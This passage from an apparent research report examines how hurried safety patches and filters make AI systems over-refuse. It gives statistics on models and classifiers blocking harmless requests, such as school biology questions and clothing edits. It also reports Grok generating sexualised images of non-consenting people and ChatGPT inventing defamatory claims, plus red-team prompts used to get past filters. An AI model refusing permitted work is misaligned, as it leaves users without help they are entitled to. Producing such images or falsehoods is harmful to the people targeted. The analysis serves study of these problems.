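|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard refusal training** | 66% | 5% | 41% | 7% |
| **With harmless XSTest questions** | 47% | 5% | 41% | 9% |
| **With the extra stage** | 29% | 6% | 15% | 9% |

The extra stage reduced over-refusal a lot with little loss of safety, although Llama-3-8B's score on one knowledge test fell from 45% to 39%. Simply adding the harmless questions helped only one of the two models, a weaker result than Xue and López-Ávila got with matched examples. There may have been too few questions, since XSTest's 250 would have been only about 1% of the training data. Another possible reason is that the questions did not match the harmful requests in the set.

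Harmful examples can outweigh harmless ones in training even when the harmless ones are correctly labelled. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the gradients of harmful examples closely resemble one another, so their effects add up, while the gradients of helpful answers vary much more, so their effects add up less. For harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the combined gradient from the harmful examples was also more similar to the gradient for refusing than to the gradient for answering.

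Ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced set can still help a model that already over-refuses. Chen and colleagues trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that resembled harmful requests. On hard OR-Bench prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's over-refusal fell from 74% to 34%, but its unsafe responses on a collection of safety tests rose from 0.2% to 2.1%. The same training slightly increased over-refusal on those prompts in Google's Gemma-7B, from 38% to 42%.

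The paper's own method removes the part of each lookalike's gradient that overlaps with the main refusal directions, and pushes the internal representations apart. It reduced over-refusal to 23% in Llama and 30% in Gemma. This takes more engineering than adding examples, so it is less likely to appear in a rushed patch.

### The opening line of a refusal

The wording of the refusals also affects over-refusal. Kim and Kim split each training refusal into a statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains the danger. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with partial refusals of harmless questions counted as over-refusal.

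| Form of the training refusals | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Harmful compliance (AdvBench) | Harmful compliance (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-style statement, then rationale** | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| **Statement alone** | 52% | 3% | 2% |
| **One of 15 varied statements, then rationale** | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| **Rationale alone** | 29% | 2% | 6% |
| **Rationale that names the requested action** | 20% | 4% | 5% |

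The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because it had learned to refuse questions about blowing up a house. The model trained on rationales alone explained how to blow up the balloon and still warned against blowing up the house.

Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare, but harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct tripled from a low base. On four tests with prompts designed to trick the model into complying, average harmful compliance was almost the same, at 20% for rationales alone and 21% for both parts.

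A further experiment suggests that the repeated opening causes much of the over-refusal, whatever its wording. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", over-refusal on XSTest was 56%, almost as high as with the refusal statements. Liu and colleagues also found that responses in safety datasets are much more repetitive than those in general training data. In their experiment, over-refusal rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety data grew from zero to 40%. This is weaker evidence, though, because it is odd for a model to refuse 63% of harmless questions without any safety data.

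In another experiment, Kim and Kim added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained "shoot", and left the other responses as rationales. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%. Its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. There were only 50 test questions per word, so the drop amounts to eight questions, but similar experiments with four other words also reduced answers to questions containing the chosen word.

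A stock apology is the quickest refusal to write, so a developer in a hurry could easily paste the same one under every harmful request. Removing the apologies later is also quick because a language model can do it automatically, as one did for Kim and Kim.

### A worked example: clothing in photographs

Suppose a company's AI photo editor has been undressing people in pictures, and the company trains it to refuse. Staff collect several hundred requests for such edits, pair each with the same apology, and include no harmless requests to edit clothing. Nearly all the collected requests mention clothing, use a verb such as "remove", and ask for a naked or sexualised result, but only the last of these features makes them harmful.

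A simple model shows what can go wrong. Assume that the editor's tendency to refuse depends on a score, which starts at −3 and rises by a certain weight for each cue present:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Before the patch, all the weights are zero and the editor refuses about 5% of requests. The three cues always appear together in the training data, so training can't separate their effects and gives each the same weight, say 2. A typical harmful request then scores −3 + 6 = 3, and the editor refuses it 95% of the time.

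A request to remove a stain from a shirt contains two of the cues and scores 1, so the editor refuses it 73% of the time. A harmful request in unfamiliar words, with neither a clothing term nor a verb of removal, contains only one cue and scores −1, so the editor refuses it 27% of the time.

If staff add requests to remove stains, scarves and lint, each paired with the finished edit, the first two cues appear with both refusals and edits, so they no longer predict a refusal. Ideally, the model then bases its refusals only on the sexualised result.

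| Request | Refused after the first patch | Refused after adding harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful, usual wording** | 95% | 95% |
| **Harmless clothing edit** | 73% | 5% |
| **Harmful, unfamiliar wording** | 27% | 95% |

In this example, the harmless edits fix both errors. The results are less clean in real training, where protection fell in the experiments with matched examples. A real editor may also recognize nudity well enough before the patch to give that cue more weight from the start.

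Tests of deployed photo editors suggest that an instruction's wording strongly influences whether they block it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, sent 5,940 combinations of images and instructions to editors including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. Gemini blocked 87.1% of the edits with harmful instructions and 14.0% of the harmless edits, while GPT blocked 81.6% and 11.5%, respectively. When the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the picture was safe.

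Both editors also blocked about a fifth of requests to hide or anonymise the sensitive parts of unsafe images. A customer trying to blur a naked stranger in a beach photo could plausibly be refused. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to particular keywords.

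The experiments did not include clothing edits or compare the editors before and after a patch. The editors may also have external filters, so we can't tell from the results how much of the blocking comes from refusal training. The editors' decisions depended most on the picture when the request involved sexual images, which is some reason to hope that a clothing patch would do better than the simple model predicts.

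### Which steps would haste remove?

Writing matched harmless examples seems the easiest step to skip. The complaint that prompts a patch supplies the harmful requests, but someone has to think of harmless ones that resemble them. A ready-made collection of harmless examples is quicker to use but may not work as well. López-Ávila and colleagues first used harmless examples with answers from another model, and the patched Qwen model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. When they replaced those answers with automatically checked ones from Qwen itself, the rate fell to 5.2%, but unsafe responses increased modestly.

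Automatic checks can discard the most useful examples. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that collects harmless requests phrased like attempts to trick a model, samples four responses to each, and keeps the request if at least one response isn't a refusal. The model refused 17.5% of the time overall, and the method discarded 9% of the requests. If every request had been equally likely to be refused, only about 0.1% (0.175⁴) would have been discarded. The discarded requests are the ones the model refuses most consistently, so they are probably the ones it most needs to learn from.

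A hurried developer may also collect a set of harmful requests that is too narrow. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse harmful questions was more likely to comply when the same kind of request was phrased as an instruction. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports a related problem in models that read images and text. Training had linked some common question words to refusing and others to answering, which caused both over-refusal and harmful compliance.

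López-Ávila and colleagues lost almost 20% of their harmful requests because the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal on the first attempt. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 0.2%. Keeping these difficult requests seems sensible, though the experiment did not establish that it made the final model better. The run with repeated attempts and no harmless examples refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, so a fuller set of harmful requests does not replace harmless ones.

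A retest on harmless requests would have revealed that model's over-refusal immediately. López-Ávila and colleagues also saved a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and found that later copies sometimes refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe responses. A developer has to measure both kinds of error to choose between the copies.

Existing tests can save some of this work. *OVERT* (2025), a paired test set for image generators, contains 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones. But it tests how models generate images from text descriptions, so the company with the faulty photo editor would still have to write its own test requests for clothing edits.

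These experiments support the claim that leaving out matched harmless examples makes over-refusal worse, at least in models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. They provide much less support for the claim that a deadline forces developers to leave out such examples. GPT-4o produced the 248 matched examples that Xue and colleagues used, and one person could check them all in a little over eight hours, at two minutes each. A developer could fit that into two days but not into a single afternoon.

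## What do filters added around a model block by mistake?

A developer with only an afternoon to make a fix will usually add a filter around the model instead of changing the model, since a filter is quick to ship and easy to switch off. The options range from disabling a whole feature to training a classifier for weeks, and each can both block harmless requests and let harmful ones through.

### Closing off a subject or a group of users

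Removing a feature blocks every harmless use of it, and prevents the harmful uses only if people can't get the same result another way.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It mentioned no legal deadline, so the company seems to have hurried by choice.

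Anthropic later estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Given that delay, the broad block looks reasonable, because biologists kept the model they already had and everyone else got a better one sooner. The same block would do more harm if it were patched into a model biologists already relied on.

A company can also keep the feature and limit who may use it. OpenAI offers security workers two levels of vetted access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. X restricted Grok's image tools by user and by country in January 2026.

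These rules depend on who is asking instead of what they ask for, so they block a hospital's security officer who hasn't been vetted but allow a vetted employee with bad intentions. Limits by country are even cruder. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company released Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, so a European security team couldn't use it, however harmless its work was.

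### The names ChatGPT couldn't say

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT failed when it had to write the name "David Mayer". It displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, as Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. A hard-coded filter on the model's output caused the failures, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database.

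The first name the filter blocked was probably Hood's. ChatGPT had invented damaging claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, dated the filter to April 2023, just after that settlement, in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*.

A deadline played a part here. Reuters reported at the time that Hood's lawyers had given OpenAI 28 days to correct the errors or face a possible defamation suit. The deadline came from a private party, not a regulator, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI would have built a better filter with more time. But it is a rare case in which a time limit came shortly before a filter that blocked harmless requests.

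Willison (2024) noted that several of the other people had also complained that ChatGPT defamed them. It is less clear how David Mayer got onto the list. Reddit users suspected a link to David Mayer de Rothschild, but Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a copy of Edwards's article, says no evidence supports this. Zoeller (2024), interpreting events from outside OpenAI, argued in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name* that the company had "cut some corners on regulatory compliance".

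The filter matched names regardless of context. ChatGPT couldn't write about any of the many people called David Mayer or finish a harmless summary of Zittrain's work. Yet somebody who asked about Hood by his office instead of his name could presumably still have received the false story. The filter also covered only the consumer apps. Willison reported that OpenAI's API was unaffected, so the filter provided no protection in other companies' products built on the API.

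### The phrases Copilot wouldn't draw

Microsoft's Copilot image generator sometimes produced violent or sexual pictures that users hadn't asked for. Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained internally, then wrote to US senators in January 2024 and later to the chair of the FTC, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that by 8 March, Copilot was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (a reference to cannabis).

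Press accounts of the case mention no legal deadline. Microsoft acted after a complaint to a regulator and the publicity that followed. By then, it had known about Jones's concerns for at least two months.

The blocked phrases are harmless in themselves. The generator turned an ordinary political phrase into a disturbing picture, and filtering the phrase blocked innocent users without fixing the generator. Checking the finished picture would have addressed the problem more directly. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the list included the misspelling "pro choce", which suggests that staff were adding strings one at a time.

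The list also missed a lot. ForkLog's *Microsoft Moderates Copilot Requests* noted that the prompt "car accident" still produced pools of blood. Adding "car accident" to the list would have blocked people illustrating a road safety leaflet, and other phrases could still have produced images of blood. China's recommended library of 10,000 keywords would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

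Copilot told users that it had blocked the prompt and asked them to report mistakes. It also warned that repeated violations could lead to suspension, so a person who kept trying to make a "pro life" poster risked losing access to the tool.

### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt instruction takes about as long to write as a word list, but the model interprets it in the context of the whole conversation. A model told not to repeat false claims about the mayor Brian Hood could still discuss his real career or another person with the same name.

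The errors come from how the model interprets the instruction. It may apply a general safety warning to harmless questions that sound dangerous, as Llama 2 did, or fail to apply it to a harmful request in unfamiliar words. Even so, an instruction is usually a better emergency patch than a word list when the fault depends on meaning. A word list is more reliable for blocking a single string that must never appear, such as a leaked password.

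### What trained classifiers cost

Trained classifiers are the most precise filters, and the only ones for which developers have published refusal rates on real traffic. Anthropic's are the best documented. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what content to block or allow, and language models use it to generate examples for training the classifiers.

Further work on one filter seems to have reduced both mistaken refusals and missed harmful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai. The team then greatly expanded the rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and also stopped more harmful answers when retested on testers'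 earlier attempts to get them. The testers had not designed those attempts against the new version, so its advantage may be smaller in practice.

A third version covered only chemical weapons. The team first capped how much the filter could increase refusals of harmless requests, for example by 0.5 percentage points on a collection of real multi-turn chats and 5 points on OR-Bench. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful attempts within those limits. China's 95% refusal requirement instead encourages developers to set the catch rate first.

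On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web summary of the same work, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also blocked 95% of a large set of attempts to get chemical weapons information, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%.

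The same experiment included something close to a hurried filter. Instead of training a classifier, a developer can instruct an existing model to judge each request, which might take a day. The team tried three versions of this, one with 32 worked examples. All three added more refusals than the trained classifiers, let more harmful attempts through and cost more to run. This supports the idea that haste can increase both kinds of error, though the team was testing its own invention against the alternatives, and today's models would probably be better judges.

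### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic's next system takes much less compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs, all meant to block help with the same broad class of weapons. The last column shows how often paid testers found a serious weakness.

| Design | Production queries refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Weaknesses per million test queries |
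|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate checks on question and answer** | 0.073% | 100 | 19 |
| **One check on both together** | 0.038% | 150 | 9 |
| **Cheap check, then a better one** | 0.036% | 28 | 9 |
| **Final system** | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5 |

Checking the answer together with the question roughly halved both the refusals and the weaknesses. A list of reagents that looks alarming by itself may look ordinary when it answers a question about school chemistry. The differences in the last column are uncertain, because the testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses in the four designs.

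The final system first uses a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal activity and costs almost nothing to run. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of flagged exchanges got through. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would have refused about 110 times as much traffic.

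The 0.05% figure comes from a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system ran alongside the live service, and the team counted what it flagged. The count includes correct flags, so the share of queries flagged by mistake must be lower. Running the system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

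Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the newer design's 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which is more than seven times as high, but those two figures aren't directly comparable because the older one counted conversations, the newer one counts queries, and the filters covered different weapons. The newer design's improvements in computing needs and protection are much larger than its reduction in refusals.

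The average refusal rate over all traffic is also a poor measure for the people most likely to be refused, because most users never ask about anything close to a weapon. The 2025 classifiers caused a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A filter that refuses only one query in 2,000 overall could still block a chemistry teacher every week.

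### Biology and cybersecurity filters in 2026

The filters on Fable 5 cover much more than weapons and block much more. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on total disruption, not a false positive rate.

In June 2026, the anonymous tester seconds0 measured false positives by giving Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

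| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| **High-school biology** | 15 |
| **Virology** | 11 |
| **College chemistry** | 9 |
| **College medicine** | 8 |
| **Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security** | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects in the test, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary requests that Fable 5 refused. The filter blocked school biology more than virology, which seconds0 also emphasised, but a gap of four questions in 15 could easily be chance. The test clearly shows that the filter was not separating school biology from dangerous research, which fits Anthropic's account that it deliberately blocked nearly the whole subject.

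Some blocks had no visible connection to the request. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 after a message that said only "hello", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Fable's filters check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files. Such material might have triggered the block, though Famulare said no files or project content were involved.

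Anthropic didn't publish the biology fallback rates from before or after it retrained the classifier in August, so readers can't convert the 85% reduction into a false positive rate. If the new classifier had blocked 85% fewer of seconds0's 43 questions, it would still have blocked six or seven. Fable 5 is also still designed to send questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to a weaker model.

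Cybersecurity is harder, because permission is often the only difference between a legitimate penetration test and a break-in. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It deliberately blocks penetration testing and a large fraction of "low-risk" work, but counts blocks on benign tasks such as debugging and log analysis as likely false positives. An authorised penetration tester would probably call being blocked a mistake too, so a company's false positive rate depends partly on what it intends to block.

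Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1, released in September, than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5's filters often blocked this. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

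OpenAI has published less. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it warned that its new cybersecurity monitors might affect legitimate security work "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and points to dozens of user complaints about routine programming being flagged. Complaints can show that false positives happen, but measuring how often requires the number of harmless requests.

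### How filters compare with refusal training

The table compares three common filters with refusal fine-tuning. The entries describe typical cases.

| | Word list | System prompt | Trained classifier | Refusal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to ship** | Hours | Hours | Weeks | Weeks, mostly for data and testing |
| **How to undo it** | Delete the entry | Restore the old text | Restore the old version | Roll back the whole model |
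| **What the user sees** | An error or notice | A refusal in the model's words | A notice or a weaker model's answer | A refusal in the model's words |
| **Use of context** | None | Whole conversation | Depends on the design | Whole conversation |
| **Where it applies** | Products that use the list | One product | Products that run the classifier | Everywhere the model runs |

Filters are faster to add and easier to undo than safety training. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, they also protected better against determined users. On a sample of testers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. These prototype classifiers refused 44% of traffic, but the improved version had an even lower rate of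 harmful answers.

Users can usually deal with a refusal by the model itself more easily than with a filter's block, because the model can explain its objection and they can clarify the question. ChatGPT's name filter ended the chat without giving a reason. Fable 5 normally displays a notice and labels the weaker model's substitute answer, but the conversation then stays on that model. If the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. OpenAI at first moved some Codex users to another model without telling them. A post in its forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to add notices.

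Filters also behave differently from one product to the next. Fable 5's apps automatically pass a blocked request to an Opus model, but API customers must set this up themselves, and until they do, the request stops. The improved biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, the same harmless question to Fable 5 could therefore be answered in one place and blocked in another. A developer or regulator who tests a patch only in the main app would miss these differences.

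### Why do temporary filters stay?

Some evidence suggests that emergency filters outlast the emergency, but it is thin. The clearest example is ChatGPT's name filter, which was still running about 20 months after the Hood settlement. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within about a week of the Reddit complaints, but other names remained blocked. A Techdirt reader also recalled in a comment that Google removed some faulty categories from a product and, years later, had still not found a way to restore them. This is hearsay, but it is plausible that a quick fix ends the scandal and, with it, the pressure to find a better fix.

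The cost rule for thresholds suggests another reason old filters stay in place. If OpenAI removed a name and ChatGPT defamed that person again, the company could face a lawsuit. Leaving the name blocked did the company almost no harm, since few people asked about Brian Hood and those who did got an unexplained error message. An engineer who deletes an old filter also takes the blame if the harm returns, and gets little credit for restoring harmless answers.

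Fable 5's biology filter lasted only two months in its broadest form. It affected many paying customers, who could see when it triggered, and Anthropic could count the fallbacks. Few of the people who ran into ChatGPT's name filter could have known it existed until "David Mayer" made the news.

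## What happened when regulators set deadlines for deployed AI products?

Regulators set short deadlines for ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, for Google's Gemini in India in 2024 and for Grok in several countries in 2026. People lost harmless uses of all three products, mostly because of blocks on a whole country, subject or group of users rather than a model misjudging a request. No published test seems to have compared how any of these products handled the same harmless requests before and after the change, so nobody outside the companies knows how far over-refusal rose.

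| | ChatGPT in Italy | Gemini in India | Grok in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Explain data use, check ages, respect data rights | Stop unlawful answers and report on compliance | Stop sexualised images of children and of people who hadn't consented |
| **Deadline** | 30 April 2023 | 15 days from 1 March 2024 | 72 hours (India), four days (UK), five days (California) |
| **Change shipped** | Notices, forms and an age check | Refusal of election questions | Paywall, then blocks on revealing clothing |
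| **Harmful outputs afterwards** | False claims about people remained possible | No systematic test | Continued in tests from January to March 2026 |
| **Harmless uses lost** | Everything, for about four weeks | Ordinary election questions | Image tools on X for non-paying users, and possibly harmless edits |

### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. In April the Garante listed the changes it required before it would lift the order, and gave OpenAI until 30 April to make most of them.

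OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April. It had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and given Europeans a form to object to their data being used in training. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. A child could get past this check by lying, and the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of September to introduce proper age verification.

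These changes weren't meant to alter which questions ChatGPT refused, so the case is weak evidence about safety patches. They also did little about false statements. OpenAI told the Garante that it couldn't yet correct what the model said about a person, and offered deletion instead.

Italians lost harmless uses only during the four weeks before OpenAI shipped the changes. The deadline probably did little to hurry OpenAI, which already had a strong reason to finish quickly because it couldn't serve its Italian users until it did.

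### Gemini in India, 2024

In February 2024, a user posted Gemini's answer when asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini had replied that some experts described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. On 1 March, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users, and to report on their compliance within 15 days.

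On 12 March, with four days left, Google announced that it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer in India. People who asked such questions got a reply that Gemini was still learning how to answer them, with a suggestion to try Google Search.

Google attributed the restriction to "an abundance of caution" about elections, not to the advisory. In December 2023, two months before the Modi answer, it had announced that it would restrict election questions in its chatbot ahead of the US election. The Indian dispute may have brought the restriction forward or made it broader, but Google didn't invent it to meet the deadline. The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, a day before the reports were due, and dropped the permission requirement, but Google kept the restriction.

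It isn't clear that the original answer was harmful. The minister treated it as unlawful, while a researcher in another country might count a refusal to discuss Modi's critics as over-refusal. Because the restriction covered a subject rather than a kind of answer, nobody had to decide whether the answer was harmful. The restriction also blocked ordinary questions about parties and candidates, though people could find most of those answers through a search engine.

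### The demands on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, the social network Musk also owns. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform, and many used it to digitally undress the people in them.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why Grok was worse than earlier "nudifier" apps. Users had to find an app, upload a photo of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply to Grok replaced all these steps, which made a slow patch unusually harmful.

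Estimates of the scale vary with the dates and definitions used. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 11,000 an hour. About 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour over a single day, or 85% of everything Grok posted, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the Paris non-profit AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

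Governments reacted within days. The table sets their main demands beside the changes that X and xAI made.

| Date in 2026 | Demand or official action | Change or reply by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| **2 January** | India asks for a report within 72 hours | |
| **About 4 January** | | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children |
| **5 January** | The UK regulator Ofcom asks for an explanation by 9 January | |
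| **7 January** | India's extended deadline | X replies to India |
| **8 January** | European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok | |
| **9 January** | Ofcom's deadline | X replies to Ofcom; image tools limited to paying users |
| **10–11 January** | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| **12 January** | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| **14 January** | California opens an investigation | X announces a block on showing real people in revealing clothing |
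| **16 January** | California orders xAI to stop and wants a response within five days | |
| **20 January** | | Date xAI later gives for worldwide restrictions |
| **26 January** | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| **26 March** | Dutch court prohibits undressing images, with daily penalties | |

India made the most extensive demands. In a letter quoted at length in ANI's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*, the technology ministry told X to immediately review how Grok processed prompts and generated images, to prevent it from producing "nudity, sexualisation, sexually explicit or otherwise unlawful content in any form". Taken literally, this would rule out a Renaissance nude. X could lose its legal immunity for users' posts if it failed to comply, but the ministry threatened no penalty for blocking too much.

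The 72-hour deadline, however, was for a report on the measures X had "adopted or proposed", so X could in principle have met it with a plan rather than a completed fix. X asked for two more days and replied on 7 January. Sinha (2026) reports in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that the government found the reply long but lacking detail about what X had removed and what safeguards it planned. A month later, India cut the time allowed for complying with official takedown orders to three hours.

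Ofcom (2026) likewise gave X until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect people in the UK. X replied in time, but Ofcom still opened a formal investigation three days after the deadline, which could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company facing such a penalty would want to have some protective step to report, even though Ofcom hadn't told X to make a particular change by the deadline.

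### What X and xAI changed

The first change was a paywall, with Grok announcing on 9 January that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. According to Nolan, the UK prime minister's spokesperson objected that X had made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service". X could identify paying users more easily, but Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods.

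The paywall must have stopped many images of every kind. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that verified users, most of whom pay, made 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the total fell by about 78%. If other users had also been making the same mix of images as everyone else, with 53% showing someone in minimal attire, then for every 100 images Grok used to make, the paywall prevented about 41 of that kind and 37 others.

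This is only a rough guide to harm, since a picture of an invented character in a swimsuit is usually harmless and a picture of someone fully clothed can be humiliating. But it illustrates that payment is a poor way to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures users had sexualised, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

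In a second change, X said on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever this is illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), so the same request could have different results in different countries.

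Neither part covered all of Grok. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok then largely ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. People could also still make sexual images in private through Grok's own app and website. The different handling of bikinis and leotards suggests that the patch blocked particular garments, either through training or with a list. A hurried developer might well do that, but xAI hasn't published how the patch worked.

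xAI later said that it had gone further. In a letter of 6 March, its lawyers said that worldwide restrictions on showing real people in revealing attire had been in place since "at least 20 January". They listed the Grok feature inside X, the Grok account on X and the chatbot at grok.com. When the letter came before a Dutch judge, the judge noted that this list apparently left out the standalone phone app.

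### Did the harmful images stop?

On X itself, AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10% on 13–14 January. This is the only before-and-after measurement in the case, and the clothing block may not explain the drop. X announced the block late on 14 January, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, so most of the second sample probably came from before the announcement. X may have switched the block on earlier, the paywall may have changed who was using the tool, or the publicity may have frightened some users off.

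The private chatbot was much worse. Nine Reuters journalists in the US and UK sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't consented. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February, and the numbers below come from the Irish Examiner's version, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

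In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. By then, xAI's worldwide restrictions had supposedly been in force for at least a week.

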